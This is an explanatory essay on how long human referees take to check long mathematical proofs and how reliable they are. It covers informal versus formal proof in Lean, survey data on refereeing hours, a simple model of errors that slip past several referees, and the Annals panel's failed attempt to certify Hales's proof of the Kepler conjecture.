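# Time and reliability of human refereeing of long mathematical proofs

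## What it means to check a proof

A mathematical proof is an argument that deduces a statement, the theorem, from axioms and previously proved theorems. Anyone with enough training can in principle check a proof by reading it, but the job falls mostly to referees, the experts whom a journal asks to judge whether a submitted paper is correct, new and worth publishing. One or two referees are usually enough for a paper of ordinary length. But a few proofs run to hundreds or thousands of pages, and checking them has taken years, exhausted the people doing it, or failed to produce agreement. The best-known cases are Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture (on the densest way to pack equal balls), the classification of finite simple groups (a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry) and Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture (on the prime factors of whole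 numbers a, b and c with a + b = c). AI systems now write proofs too, some of them far longer than any referee could read, which makes these older cases newly relevant.

### Informal and formal proof

Proofs in journals are less like long calculations than like arguments that one expert addresses to others. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, drew on 95 interviews, nearly all with journal editors, and more than 100 referee reports and letters. He explains that authors deliberately leave out routine steps, because a proof with everything written down would be too long for anyone to take in. They mark these omissions with phrases such as "it is easy to see that". What is easy depends on the reader, and a serious error may be in the very step that the author thought too routine to write down.

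Here is a complete informal proof that the sum of two even whole numbers is even:

> Let x and y be even. Then x = 2k and y = 2p for some whole numbers k and p. So x + y = 2(k + p), which is even.

No mathematician would ask for more detail, but the reader still has to fill in a fair amount. *Prove that the sum of two even integers is even* spells out some of it in annotations. The letters x and y stand for any two even numbers, so a proof for them covers every pair. k and p have to be different letters because x and y may be different numbers. The last step fails unless k + p is a whole number.

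A formal proof supplies all of this. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, define it as a derivation in a fixed system that makes every dependency, from the axioms to the conclusion, precise enough for a machine to check. The version below follows an example in the introductory textbook for Lean, a widely used language for formal proofs:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

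theorem sum_even (x y : Nat) (hx : IsEven x) (hy : IsEven y) :
    IsEven (x + y) :=
  Exists.elim hx (fun k (hk : x = 2 * k) =>
  Exists.elim hy (fun p (hp : y = 2 * p) =>
    Exists.intro (k + p)
      (calc x + y
        _ = 2 * k + 2 * p := by rw [hk, hp]
        _ = 2 * (k + p)   := by rw [Nat.mul_add])))
```

The first line defines n to be even if there is a k with n = 2k. The theorem takes two numbers and the facts `hx` and `hy` that they are even. `Exists.elim` lets the proof name a number that is known to exist, and the proof uses it twice, once for k and once for p. `Exists.intro` lets one prove that a number with some property exists by giving an example, here k + p, and proving that it has the property. The last two lines do this. `Nat.mul_add` is the distributive law, which is already a theorem in Lean's library.

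The textbook then shortens the same proof to a couple of lines, and Lean fills in the rest. So a formal proof can also omit steps, but only those that software can restore by itself. A trained reader has to restore the steps missing from an informal proof.

In research mathematics, formal proofs are much larger than informal ones. DeDeo and Duede compare two versions of the proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result about sets of numbers or vectors that are nearly closed under addition. The informal paper has about 13,000 words and seventeen labelled results, such as theorems and lemmas. The Lean version has at least 910 declarations (separately stated definitions and results). Even if one also counts the paper's numbered formulas and the definitions in its prose, the Lean version has about ten times as many items.

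The standard view among philosophers is that an informal proof is correct if someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. Few people ever do the work. Day to day, mathematicians rely on something closer to what the philosopher Gila Hanna calls "acceptable proof", meaning whatever meets the standards of qualified mathematicians (her distinction appears in *Evidence, Proofs, and Derivations*, 2019). Refereeing is the most organized way to find out whether a paper meets those standards.

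### How a journal referees a paper

Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove point out that mathematicians cite results from the literature without checking the proofs in detail. They therefore rely on whoever did check them. The London Mathematical Society's published procedure for its *Journal* is a fair example of how journals organize this checking. An editor first looks at the submission and may reject it outright. Otherwise, the editor asks several independent experts whether it is likely to meet the journal's standards, and the editors for that area of mathematics discuss the answers. The editor asks one or more referees for an in-depth report only after this discussion.

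The referees are volunteers. They know who wrote the paper, but the author doesn't know who they are. They deal only with the journal, so they have to send any question about an obscure step through the editor. Practice varies, however. When two referees worked through Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Wiles got clarifying questions by email every day. After reading the report, the editors accept the paper, reject it or ask for substantial revisions, and a revised version may go back to the referees. In 2024 the *Journal* accepted around 83% of the papers that it sent to full review.

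Editors at the top journals first ask a senior mathematician for a "quick opinion" on whether a paper's results would deserve publication if the proofs were right. Someone else, often younger and less busy, later checks the proofs. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness*, traces this practice to the early 2000s, when submissions were growing much faster than the supply of experts.

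One person often does that second job, partly because it is so laborious. The International Mathematical Union's *Best Current Practices for Mathematics Journals* (2021) recommends at least three reports because referees sometimes make mistakes.

A referee's report covers more than errors. The template that the Mathematical Association of America offers new referees has room for a summary, the paper's relation to earlier work, its interest, originality and writing, and a recommendation. *A Primer of Mathematical Writing, Second Edition* (2016) includes "Is it correct?" among several questions for referees, and says they should be confident of their answer even if they have not checked every detail.

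Authors remain responsible for their proofs even after a favourable report. Referees normally give an opinion on correctness, but the International Mathematical Union leaves ultimate responsibility with the authors. The London Mathematical Society tells people who submit solutions to famous problems that they must provide convincing proofs and that the journal has no duty to find the errors. An ordinary report usually conveys a belief that the proof is probably correct, which is weaker than certification, a statement by a referee or panel that they have checked the proof and that it is correct.

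### Four judgements and five defects

A recommendation to publish can rest on four judgements: that the theorem is true, that the written proof establishes it, that people can understand the proof, and that the paper is worth publishing. Any one of these can hold while the others fail, except that a valid proof guarantees that its theorem is true.

It is easy to confuse whether a theorem is true with whether an argument proves it. DeDeo and Duede give an argument for the undisputed theorem that there is no largest prime number. Suppose that N is the largest prime, and let M be one more than the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to N. No number from 2 to N divides M. Therefore M is prime, and it is larger than N, which is a contradiction.

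The theorem is true, but the proof wrongly infers that M is prime because no number from 2 to N divides it. For N = 5, M is 121, which is 11 × 11. A referee who already believes the theorem can easily miss this error. A formal proof of the theorem would confirm that there is no largest prime, but it wouldn't show whether this particular argument works unless it followed the same steps.

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, considers a long AI-generated proof that software has verified but nobody understands, including the people who prompted the system. In his view, mathematicians should treat a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete. One could reply that the theorem is still established, and that someone who only wants to use it has what they need. This disagreement is about what a proof is for, since both sides accept that this one is correct.

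A correct, clearly written paper can still be dull. One editor told Greiffenhagen that most rejected papers are turned down because they are not interesting enough, rather than because of mistakes.

When something is wrong with the proof itself, the damage varies enormously:

- A misprint is a slip that readers correct without thinking. In the proof about even numbers, the author might write y = 2k where y = 2p belongs, and then carry on correctly with 2(k + p).
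- A missing hypothesis leaves the theorem false as stated but true once the author adds a condition. "The sum of two even numbers is larger than either of them" fails for 0 and 2. It holds for positive numbers.
- A repairable gap is a step that the written proof does not justify but that somebody can justify without changing the plan. The argument about primes has one. Replace "M is prime" with "some prime p divides M". No number from 2 to N divides M, so p is larger than N, and the contradiction goes through.
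- A fatal gap is one that nobody can fill by the paper's methods. The theorem may still be true. Alfred Kempe's 1879 argument that four colours are enough for any map, which Greiffenhagen lists among the famous mistakes, was of this sort, and mathematicians needed almost another century and a computer to prove the theorem.
- A false theorem is beyond repair, because no proof of it exists. Suppose that the author writes x = 2k and y = 2k, gets x + y = 4k, and announces that the sum of two even numbers is always a multiple of 4. But 2 + 4 is 6.

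The same repeated letter is harmless in the first of these examples but ruins the proof in the last, so how bad a defect looks on the page is a poor guide to what depends on it.

Referees seldom find a plain error. More often, according to Greiffenhagen, they get stuck at a passage they can't follow, and they may be unable to tell whether it contains a repairable gap, a fatal one, or a step that is clear to someone who knows the area better. They find out by asking the author, who tries to fill the gap, often succeeds, and occasionally withdraws the paper. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, likewise distinguishes accepted proofs whose flaws people could correct, because the plan of the proof was robust, from those that turned out to be fundamentally wrong.

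### Proof assistants and kernels

A proof assistant is software that mechanically checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Examples include Lean, HOL Light, Isabelle and Rocq. Formalization means rewriting a theorem and its proof in such a language so that the software accepts them.

Very little of a proof-checking program has to be correct for its results to be reliable. This is why we can trust one over a careful referee, even though big, complicated programs have bugs.

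The instruction `by rw [hk, hp]` in the Lean proof above uses the tactic `rw`. A tactic is a helper program that looks for a way to carry out a step, in this case by rewriting x as 2k and y as 2p. It has to write out whatever it finds in full in Lean's core language. When all the tactics have done this, the proof is a single expression, called the proof term. The kernel, the small part of the system that accepts or rejects each step, then checks that every piece of the term follows by one of the basic rules and that the whole term proves exactly the statement at the top. At `Exists.intro (k + p)`, for instance, it checks that k + p is a whole number and that the next piece is a proof of x + y = 2(k + p).

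If a bug in the `rw` tactic makes it produce an invalid proof term, the kernel rejects the term. The user has wasted some time, but the system accepts no false theorem. This is why, according to the Lean reference manual, bugs in tactics do not threaten the system's soundness. Rocq also separates a large, complex assistant from a small checker, a division specialists call the de Bruijn criterion.

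The kernel's task is a bit like checking that the record of a chess game contains only legal moves. The checker has to know how the pieces move, but not why any move was good, and a game of 200 moves takes longer to check than a game of 20 but requires no more skill. Long proofs are hard on referees, who get tired and have to keep the whole argument in mind, but the kernel only needs more computing time. Gaps can't go undetected because a proof is long, either. A user who wants to skip a step can write the placeholder `sorry`, and anyone can use Lean to check whether a theorem depends on one.

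A bug in the kernel itself would still matter, but the kernel is small enough for people to examine and even rewrite from scratch. Rewriting Lean's is "not an afternoon project", according to *What is the kernel?*, but a determined amateur could do it. Slides from Lean (2026) list independent kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself. If two of them disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug.

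So a person can have good reason to believe a theorem without having read its proof, if the formal statement means what people take it to mean. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that people would need to review only a few dozen lines of definitions and theorem statements for a typical publication. The part left unread could be much longer. In the project the paper describes, a swarm of AI agents translated a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages into about 130,000 lines of Lean in one week.

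Most proofs have no formal version, and for most of the history of long proofs there was no prospect of one. Mathematicians had to appoint panels, divide the text among specialists, rewrite it, or take the author's word. AI-generated proofs, in code or in prose, put people in the same position more often and with much more to read, which raises the question of how far people can certify a proof they cannot read in full.

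## How long referees take and how much they check

An ordinary mathematics paper spends most of a year at the journal, but the referee works on it for only a day or two and usually skips some of the proofs. This is the baseline for any judgement about proofs of a thousand pages.

### Hours and months

When people complain that refereeing takes a year, they mean elapsed time, from submission to the journal's decision. The referee's working hours are a tiny part of that. Reading time, meaning one pass through the text from start to finish, is smaller still, because the referee also has to reconstruct missing steps, look up earlier results and write the report.

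The mathematicians whom Greiffenhagen interviewed estimated that refereeing an average paper takes eight to ten hours of work, though some papers take far more. One said that spending 50 hours was "not unusual", and another remembered spending about six weeks on nothing but one paper. Greiffenhagen cites figures of two to six hours for other disciplines.

In March 2009, Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove put similar questions to 27 journal editors, and 13 replied (*Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, 2010). On average, the editors gave a referee about 14 weeks for a 20-page paper. Editors who gave an estimate of how long a referee should spend checking correctness said between 5 and 80 hours, but many declined to give a number because it depends so much on the paper. Applied to a 20-page paper, that range is 15 minutes to four hours a page.

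Frederick Almgren's proof of a theorem about the smoothness of area-minimizing surfaces filled a 1,728-page preprint. At the editors' rates, checking it would take between 430 and 6,900 hours, or from 11 weeks to more than three years of full-time work. Hales, who wondered whether he could cite the theorem with confidence, wrote that he would count himself very fortunate to work through the proof in a year. That is a little over an hour a page, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours. Even this may be optimistic, since page 1,500 can depend on anything before it.

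Elapsed time is easier to measure. The London Mathematical Society's *BLMS and JLMS* (2025) reports that its *Journal* took 321 days from submission to acceptance in 2023 and 265 days in 2025. Ten hours of refereeing takes up less than a day and a half of that. The Society credits the eight-week improvement to a new editorial structure, in which seven section editors can each accept papers, and to some changes behind the scenes, none of which required anyone to read faster.

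*Publishing Without Journals* (2026), which argues for replacing journals with an open archive, attributes the rest of the time to finding referees, referees' delays, rounds of revision, and the production queue after acceptance. The production queue has nothing to do with checking, and at some journals it holds more than a year's worth of accepted papers. The American Mathematical Society publishes a yearly list of these backlogs.

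Mathematicians tolerate the delay partly because they can read the preprint in the meantime. *The potential of preprints to accelerate scholarly communication* (2013) tracked publication delays over 17 years and found no significant fall at the mathematics journals it examined, and "no real speed pressure" in the field. You can't tell from a paper's two years at a journal whether anyone read it carefully.

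### What referees read closely

Editors differ over how much checking they want. Of those who replied to Geist and colleagues, eleven answered a question about this; six thought a referee should check all the proofs in detail, and five thought checking some was enough. One of the six added that, to be reasonable, he or she was happy to find a referee who checked some.

The editors' average guess was that 52.3% of referees do a good job of checking correctness. The average was 61.3% among editors of top journals and 42.5% among editors of mid-level journals, but only four editors responded at each of these levels, so one low guess could account for much of the difference.

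Referees openly say that they do not read line by line. Greiffenhagen's interviewees look first for the outline of the argument, then for the steps they would not know how to do themselves. One opens a 70-page paper at page 37, "because I know that this is where the action has to be". An expert who has already tried and failed to prove the theorem knows where the difficulty is. Referees also slow down when something looks suspicious, such as a result that seems too strong for the methods used or a sudden drop in the level of detail.

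The rest gets much less attention. Another interviewee, who had recently refereed a 34-page paper, read the first part very carefully, found it excellent, and "simply believed the second part".

Greiffenhagen summarizes two smaller studies with similar findings. Mejia-Ramos and Weber surveyed 54 mathematicians, who differed on whether they check every detail and whether they trust certain authors. Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians and found that they typically compare a paper's results with what they already know and check in detail only those that look surprising or suspicious.

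This is a sensible way to use a few hours, but it can let unchecked steps through. When a published proof omits a step, the author may have checked it and left it out to save space, which the philosopher Don Fallis calls an enthymematic gap. Or the author may never have verified the step directly. Fallis calls this an untraversed gap, and he thinks mathematicians sometimes find it acceptable. The two look identical on the page, so the referee can't tell which kind a gap is. If the author thought an untraversed step was obvious and the referee finds it plausible and moves on, nobody has checked it.

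One editor told Greiffenhagen that older mathematicians who can see how to prove a lemma tend not to read the proof in the paper. They are then satisfied that the lemma is true without knowing whether the author's proof works.

Referees also take the author into account. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) gave nine mathematicians six arguments to evaluate, and varied whether the supposed author was a fellow mathematician or an undergraduate. Verdicts on identical arguments changed with the supposed author, and most participants accepted arguments they thought came from a colleague. This is partly reasonable, because a step that a colleague skips is probably routine, whereas a student may skip a step without knowing how to do it. Editors reason similarly. One told Geist and colleagues that almost nothing needs checking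 when the author is well known, but that everything needs checking when a good result comes from a less known author.

A famous author's hardest work may get the least scrutiny. The Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky, whom Gloeckle and colleagues quote, said that a technical argument by a trusted author is "hardly ever checked in detail" if it is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct.

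The reports that editors eventually receive vary a lot. Some referees certify that everything is correct. Others admit that they did not check every detail but are comfortable with the overall structure, and some send comments on only the first half of the paper. An editor who has already held a paper for a long time may not want to start again with a new referee. One editor told Greiffenhagen, "Most of the time, I grudgingly publish the paper as is."

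The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson has claimed that most papers in most refereed journals are not really refereed. That seems too harsh in general, given the hours that people report, although several of Greiffenhagen's editors said much the same about lower-ranked journals. One of them thought papers there could instead be refereed carefully, because less prominent referees get fewer requests and have more time.

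### Whether referees agree

Most papers have a single referee for correctness, so there is usually no second verdict to compare with the first. To get around this, Geist and colleagues used data from eight conferences where each paper had between two and seven referees. One conference was in mathematics and seven were in theoretical computer science, where the main results are also theorems. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

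> κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two referees agree on 70% of papers and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. (The study used a weighted version, which counts "accept" against "borderline" as half an agreement.)

The mathematics conference scored 0.78 and the computer science conferences between 0.20 and 0.56. Four sets of papers from neuroscience and information science averaged 0.13.

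The scores compare recommendations to accept or reject, so they do not establish that mathematicians agree about proofs. Those recommendations also depend on novelty and interest, and conference referees may openly say that they did not check the details. Löwe (2022) later argued in *Measuring the Agreement of Mathematical Peer Reviewers* that kappa cannot show from such data whether mathematics is exceptional.

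Mathematicians do sometimes disagree about whether a proof is correct, and these disagreements can be hard to settle. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees spent several weeks working on a paper with a colleague, and they did not believe it but couldn't find a mistake. Another editor asked for quick opinions on a paper and heard nothing back until someone at a party explained that the specialists doubted the result but had not found an error either.

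### Two long proofs that experts settled

Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and two of the referees spent the whole summer checking it. Wiles could easily answer most of their daily questions, but one from Nick Katz exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had missed the flaw earlier, when he attended a lecture course in which Wiles presented the proof.

Nobody, including Wiles, disputed that the gap was real. He repaired the proof in September 1994 with the help of his former student Richard Taylor, and it was published the next year.

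Grigori Perelman never submitted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture to a journal, so it had no journal referees. The conjecture is that the three-dimensional sphere is the only closed three-dimensional space in which every loop can shrink to a point. Perelman posted three extremely terse papers online in 2002 and 2003, totaling about 70 pages. Several teams worked out the missing details, and after about three years had written accounts many times longer than the originals. The teams found gaps but could fill them using Perelman's own methods.

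Both proofs had advantages that most papers lack. They solved famous problems, so some of the best people in the field were eager to know whether they were right. Each was also short enough for one person to study in full, though that could take months or years. Wiles answered questions as they came up. Several groups studied Perelman's proof separately, so comparing their accounts had a good chance of revealing one group's misreading.

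### How many errors get past several referees

A simple calculation shows what extra referees could achieve. Suppose that a proof contains N errors, and that each referee catches any given error with probability d. An error gets past one referee with probability 1 − d. If the referees are independent, so that one person's missing an error makes it no likelier that another will, it gets past k of them with probability (1 − d)^k. The expected number of errors left is therefore

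> N(1 − d)^k

With 100 errors and d = 0.7, one referee leaves 30, two leave 9 and three leave 2.7. (The 0.7 is only for illustration.)

For most purposes this is rapid progress, since many of the 100 errors would be misprints or repairable gaps. It is less impressive if the aim is to certify that the proof has no errors, because the chance that none remain after three referees is only about 6%. Raising that chance above 95% takes seven referees. If a proof ten times as long has ten times as many errors, three referees would leave about 27.

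There is a decent case for treating referees as at least partly independent. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) argues that each additional expert who finds no errors makes a substantial error less likely, because experts with different knowledge and preferences check a proof in different ways. Granville, writing as an editor, also says that referees differ widely in outlook, and that some are very picky about other people's work on their favourite topic.

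But some errors are harder for every referee to see. Suppose that every referee catches the obvious half of the errors but has only a 40% chance of catching each of the rest. The average is still 70%, and one referee still leaves 30 errors, but three referees now leave 10.8, four times as many as before. This is because only hard errors remain after the first referee, and each later referee catches on average only 40% of those that are left.

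Passages that nobody reads are worse, because d = 0 there. The last column of this table assumes that 20 of the 100 errors are in such passages and that referees catch the other 80 at the usual rate of 70%.

| Referees | All errors equally visible | Half plain, half hard to see | 20 errors in unread passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 44 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 27.2 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 10.8 | 22.2 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 2.3 | 20.1 |
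| 12 | almost 0 | 0.1 | 20 |

The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees for the proof of the Kepler conjecture. Even that many would miss all 20 errors in the passages that none of them read. Referees are likely to skip the same passages because they share a sense of what is routine and tend to know the same authors' reputations.

*Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (Hales, 2013) collects several historical errors that a whole community missed. Kempe's argument for the four-colour theorem stood for more than a decade before Percy Heawood refuted it. A theorem published in 1937 was generalized by Gustave Choquet in 1944, and R. H. Bing found a counterexample in 1948. Choquet must have thought hard about the theorem to generalize it, but he did not notice that it was false.

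The formula also treats N as fixed, although correcting a proof can introduce new errors. Greiffenhagen's interviewees describe authors who fill one gap and then have to make changes throughout the paper, sometimes creating a new problem elsewhere. A revised proof needs another check, and by then the referee may be running out of patience.

Finally, k has to be the number of people who read the same passage. If three referees each read a different third of a long proof, only one person reads each passage. The expected number of errors left is then 30, the same as if one referee had read the whole proof.

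## Certification: the Annals panel on the Kepler conjecture

The *Annals of Mathematics* asked twelve referees to certify the proof of the Kepler conjecture, an unusually strict requirement. Much of the proof was computer calculation. After about four years, the referees believed the proof was right but could not certify it.

### The 1998 proof

Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Density is the fraction of space that the balls fill. A ball of radius 1 has volume 4π/3, and in the pyramid each ball takes up 4√2 of space if we count its share of the gaps. The density is therefore

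> (4π/3) / (4√2) = π/√18 ≈ 0.74

A proof has to rule out every arrangement denser than the pyramid, and there are infinitely many possibilities to begin with, Hales told the University of Michigan's *Hales solves oldest problem in discrete geometry*. In 1953 László Fejes Tóth suggested making the problem finite by dividing space among the balls with a rule that depends only on nearby balls, then proving that every ball gets a volume of at least 4√2. This would show that no packing is denser than the pyramid.

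The obvious rule, giving each ball the points closer to its centre than to any other, fails because twelve balls can surround another so tightly that it gets a regular dodecahedron with a volume of about 5.55, less than the required 4√2 (about 5.66). A working rule has to give such a ball extra space from its neighbours, and has to do this correctly for every possible arrangement. Hales and his graduate student Samuel Ferguson needed 49 pages to state theirs, as Jeffrey Lagarias explains in the opening chapter of Hales and Ferguson's *The Kepler Conjecture* (2011). Lagarias's review *Dense sphere packings* (2015) says that even the proof that their rule shares out space properly is hard to check.

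The rest of the proof looks for an arrangement that breaks the rule's lower bound and shows that there isn't one. Hales (2022), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, outlines the steps:

1. Take a ball and its neighbours. Mark the direction of each neighbour on a sphere around the central ball, and join the marks of neighbours that are close together. This gives a plane graph, which is a network of points and lines with no crossings.
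2. Prove that the graph of any counterexample would have to meet a long list of conditions. Hales calls graphs that meet them "tame". A computer program lists all the tame graphs, and the original list had 5,128 entries.
3. For each graph, ask whether real balls could sit in that pattern. The exact conditions are too complicated to solve, so replace them with weaker, linear ones. This gives a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software handles well. If even the weaker conditions contradict each other, no such arrangement exists. Hales and Ferguson used about 100,000 linear programs.
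4. Prove the inequalities on which the other steps rely. There are about a thousand, and a typical one concerns a tetrahedron whose six edges can each have any length from 2 to 2.51.

Interval arithmetic lets a computer calculate with a whole range of lengths at once, since it can't try every length individually. Suppose we want to prove that x(1 − x) is less than 0.4 for every x from 0 to 1. Both factors are at most 1, so the product is at most 1, which is too weak. If we cut the range in half and bound each half separately, the bound falls to 0.5. With quarters it falls to 0.375, so four small calculations prove the inequality for every x in the range. But cutting the ranges of six edge lengths into quarters produces 4,096 cases, and some of the inequalities in the Kepler proof needed much finer cuts.

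The submission consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer code and data.

### Reasons for caution

Wu-Yi Hsiang of the University of California, Berkeley, had already published a proof of the Kepler conjecture, but hardly anyone believed it. He announced the proof in 1990 and submitted it to the *Annals*, where the reviewers found difficulties. Hsiang then sent it to the *International Journal of Mathematics* instead of resubmitting it to the *Annals*. The *International Journal* received the paper in November 1992 and a revised version less than four months later, and published the 93-page paper before the end of 1993.

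John Conway, Hales and two other mathematicians objected in print to Hsiang's paper, and in 1994 Hales published what he describes as explicit counterexamples to some of its claims. Hsiang stood by the paper. Hales recalls that the research area "became toxic" for a few years. Anyone who refereed the next proof knew that a journal had already published a flawed one.

The *Annals* also had the precedent of the four-colour theorem for maps, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 by using a computer to check many special cases. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals*, recalled at a Royal Society meeting that some mathematicians thought this was cheating (Thomas, 2004, *Welcome to the maths lab*).

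Others distrusted the part Appel and Haken had done by hand. The graph theorist Robin Wilson joked to Science (2005) that mathematicians over 40 couldn't believe a proof by computer, and those under 40 couldn't believe 700 pages of hand calculations. Enough doubt remained that a team led by Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour published a streamlined proof in 1995. A computer still had to go through more than a billion maps, but that took only three hours. Georges Gonthier then verified the theorem in the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq) and announced the result in December 2004.

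So mathematicians could come to trust a proof that relied heavily on computers, but it had taken a rewrite and nearly thirty years. The Kepler code was also far longer than the 1995 four-colour program, which had fewer than 3,000 lines. Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009), in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, count well over 50,000 lines for Hales's calculations and another 137,000 for Ferguson's, although Ferguson's included a lot of copied code.

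### What the referees did

In the 1990s the *Annals* had decided to accept computer proofs, because some interesting theorems seemed provable only by computer. Teams of referees had checked the computer parts thoroughly, and this worked, though it took longer than usual. MacPherson was uneasy about the role of computers in Hales's proof and consulted the rest of the editorial board before inviting Hales to submit it. The editors hoped that a complete verification of such a famous result would build confidence in computer-assisted proofs.

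The journal began the process with a conference. Gábor Fejes Tóth, a mathematician in Budapest and the son of László, led the panel of twelve. Most of the work took place in a seminar at Eötvös University over three years. In November 2001, while the review was still going on, Hales said in the University of Pittsburgh's *It's the way things stack up* (2001) that it felt like "a very long time". Editors had assured him that this was not unusual for such a long and difficult proof.

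The referees needed to know whether the programs calculated what the proof required. Rerunning them would have shown only that they gave the same answers twice. Szpiro (2006) reports in *Proving the Proof* that the referees checked for consistency, reconstructed the thinking behind each step, and studied the assumptions and logic behind the code. They also ran some computer experiments and checked a number of specific assertions in detail. In their *Guest Editors' Foreword* (2006) to the published proof, Fejes Tóth and Lagarias wrote that these assertions were "essentially correct in every case tested".

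The referees didn't read all the code, and they gave some important parts very little attention. The program that listed the tame graphs had more than 2,000 lines of Java, and the papers only sketched how it worked. According to Hales and colleagues, the referees gave it no more than "a passing glance". An error there could have been very hard to notice. If the program had missed a graph, even one that was a counterexample, nobody would have written a linear program for it, and all the later calculations would still have come out as expected.

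MacPherson eventually wrote to Hales that the referees had not been able to certify the proof and would not be able to do so in the future, "because they have run out of energy". At the Royal Society in 2004, MacPherson said "We failed" of the attempt to verify the whole proof.

### 99% certain

Fejes Tóth reported that the panel was 99% certain the proof was correct. Szpiro dates this to July 2002. Other accounts put it in 2003, which fits Thomas's chronology, in which the panel started in 1999 and gave up after four years. Some of the confusion may come from the gap between the referees' report and MacPherson's letter.

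The panel's 99% figure was a degree of belief, not a measurement. Nobody had a record of a hundred similar proofs, 99 of them correct, and the panel had not estimated an error rate from a random sample.

A sample wouldn't have justified much certainty anyway. Suppose that the referees had picked 300 of the thousand inequalities at random, checked them perfectly and found no mistakes. If ten of the thousand were false, they would have had only about a 3% chance of missing all ten. But if just one was false, the chance of missing it was 70%, and one false inequality could be enough to break the proof. (Sampling is better at finding a bug in code that many of the calculations share, because such a bug is likely to spoil a lot of them at once.)

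The referees had better grounds for confidence than a sample would have given them, because they had spent years working out why the proof was built as it was. Fejes Tóth and Lagarias describe the result as "a strong degree of conviction of the essential correctness of the proof approach". This conviction is about the approach, so a referee could hold it and still suspect a mistake in the details.

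Editors publish ordinary papers on much weaker assurances than the panel gave. But most mathematicians already believed the conjecture and wanted a proof to make them certain, which a panel that was almost sure had not done.

The outcome confused people at the time. In July 2003 the logician Alasdair Urquhart sent a message titled *Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture* to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, passing on a rumour that the referees had all given up or resigned. Another member had written that the *Annals* had accepted the paper "with an asterisk". Urquhart asked whether this meant that the journal had done its best but couldn't be sure the proof was correct, which was roughly the case.

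### Publication and a new policy

The editors decided to publish anyway. They planned to add a note warning that proofs of this type may be impossible to review in full. Hales was unhappy with the idea and started the Flyspeck project to have proof assistants check every step.

In the end the *Annals* left out the note. It printed a 121-page abridged version in 2005. The detailed proof appeared in 2006 as six papers in a special issue of *Discrete & Computational Geometry*, nearly eight years after Hales submitted it.

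The *Annals* also adopted a general policy, still on its *Editorial Board* page, of considering computer-assisted proofs of "exceptionally important" theorems. Referees check the human part in the traditional way, but the computer part "may not be checked line-by-line". Instead, they examine how the authors guarded against errors, such as by using interval arithmetic to control rounding, repeating calculations, and writing code that an interested person can readily check. The authors must also supply the code, its documentation and its output for the journal's website.

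This policy is closer to how scientists treat experiments. Thomas reports that the editors also hoped others would prove such theorems again by different methods, much as laboratories replicate each other's results. The policy is reasonable, and the editors are honest about how little the referees can promise. But a reader who sees the paper in a leading journal may not realize that the referees checked its two parts to different standards.

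It's also doubtful whether the original Kepler code would have met the new standard. The 2009 revision by Hales and colleagues describes programs in half a dozen languages, with often unexplained optimizations. The proof relies on a calculation labelled CALC-821707685, but that label doesn't appear in a search of the website that hosts the code. The American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017) are stricter about access and recommend that independent researchers be able to examine all the relevant calculations, although each research community sets its own standards.

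Most mathematicians accepted the theorem despite the panel's verdict. According to a review of the *Annals* paper in the mathematics database MathSciNet, quoted in Poonen (2018), most of the community "considered and assumed" the whole proof to be correct.

### Was it the manuscript or the proof?

MacPherson hinted in his letter that the authors were partly to blame. He wondered whether the referees' work would have "converged to a definitive answer" if they had started with a clearer manuscript.

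The manuscript was hard to read. According to Szpiro, it was a set of papers resembling lab reports, which Hales and Ferguson wrote each time the computer finished another part of the proof. The notation and definitions varied between papers. MacPherson asked them to edit the manuscript, but they didn't want to spend another year on it. Ferguson said that Hales "could spend the rest of his career simplifying the proof", and that this would not be a good use of his time.

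The alternative is that no manuscript could have made the proof checkable by people. MacPherson quoted Ian Stewart's remark that Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is like *War and Peace*, whereas Hales's is like a telephone directory. A careful reader will notice a contradiction in a novel's plot, but a wrong number in a telephone directory looks just like a right one. Fejes Tóth and Lagarias made a similar point about the inequalities, which have "little internal structure", so a reader can test them only against the calculation itself.

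Rough arithmetic suggests that each explanation is right about a different part of the proof. At the rates journal editors gave for ordinary papers, 250 pages of text would take about 60 to 1,000 hours to referee. Even if a proof this intricate took several times as long, twelve people could do it. But three gigabytes is about a million pages at 3,000 characters a page. At a minute a page, one person would need more than eight years of full-time work, too long to stay reliably attentive.

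Better writing would have helped with both the text and the programs. People who understand and trust a short program don't have to read its output, and the 1995 four-colour proof is a good example. But making the text clearer also made it longer. When Hales later wrote out the 1998 argument in more detail, it grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared that it would reach 1,000. A new way of dividing up space, which Christian Marchal introduced in 2007, shortened it. Before then, nobody knew how to write the referees a manuscript that was both short and complete.

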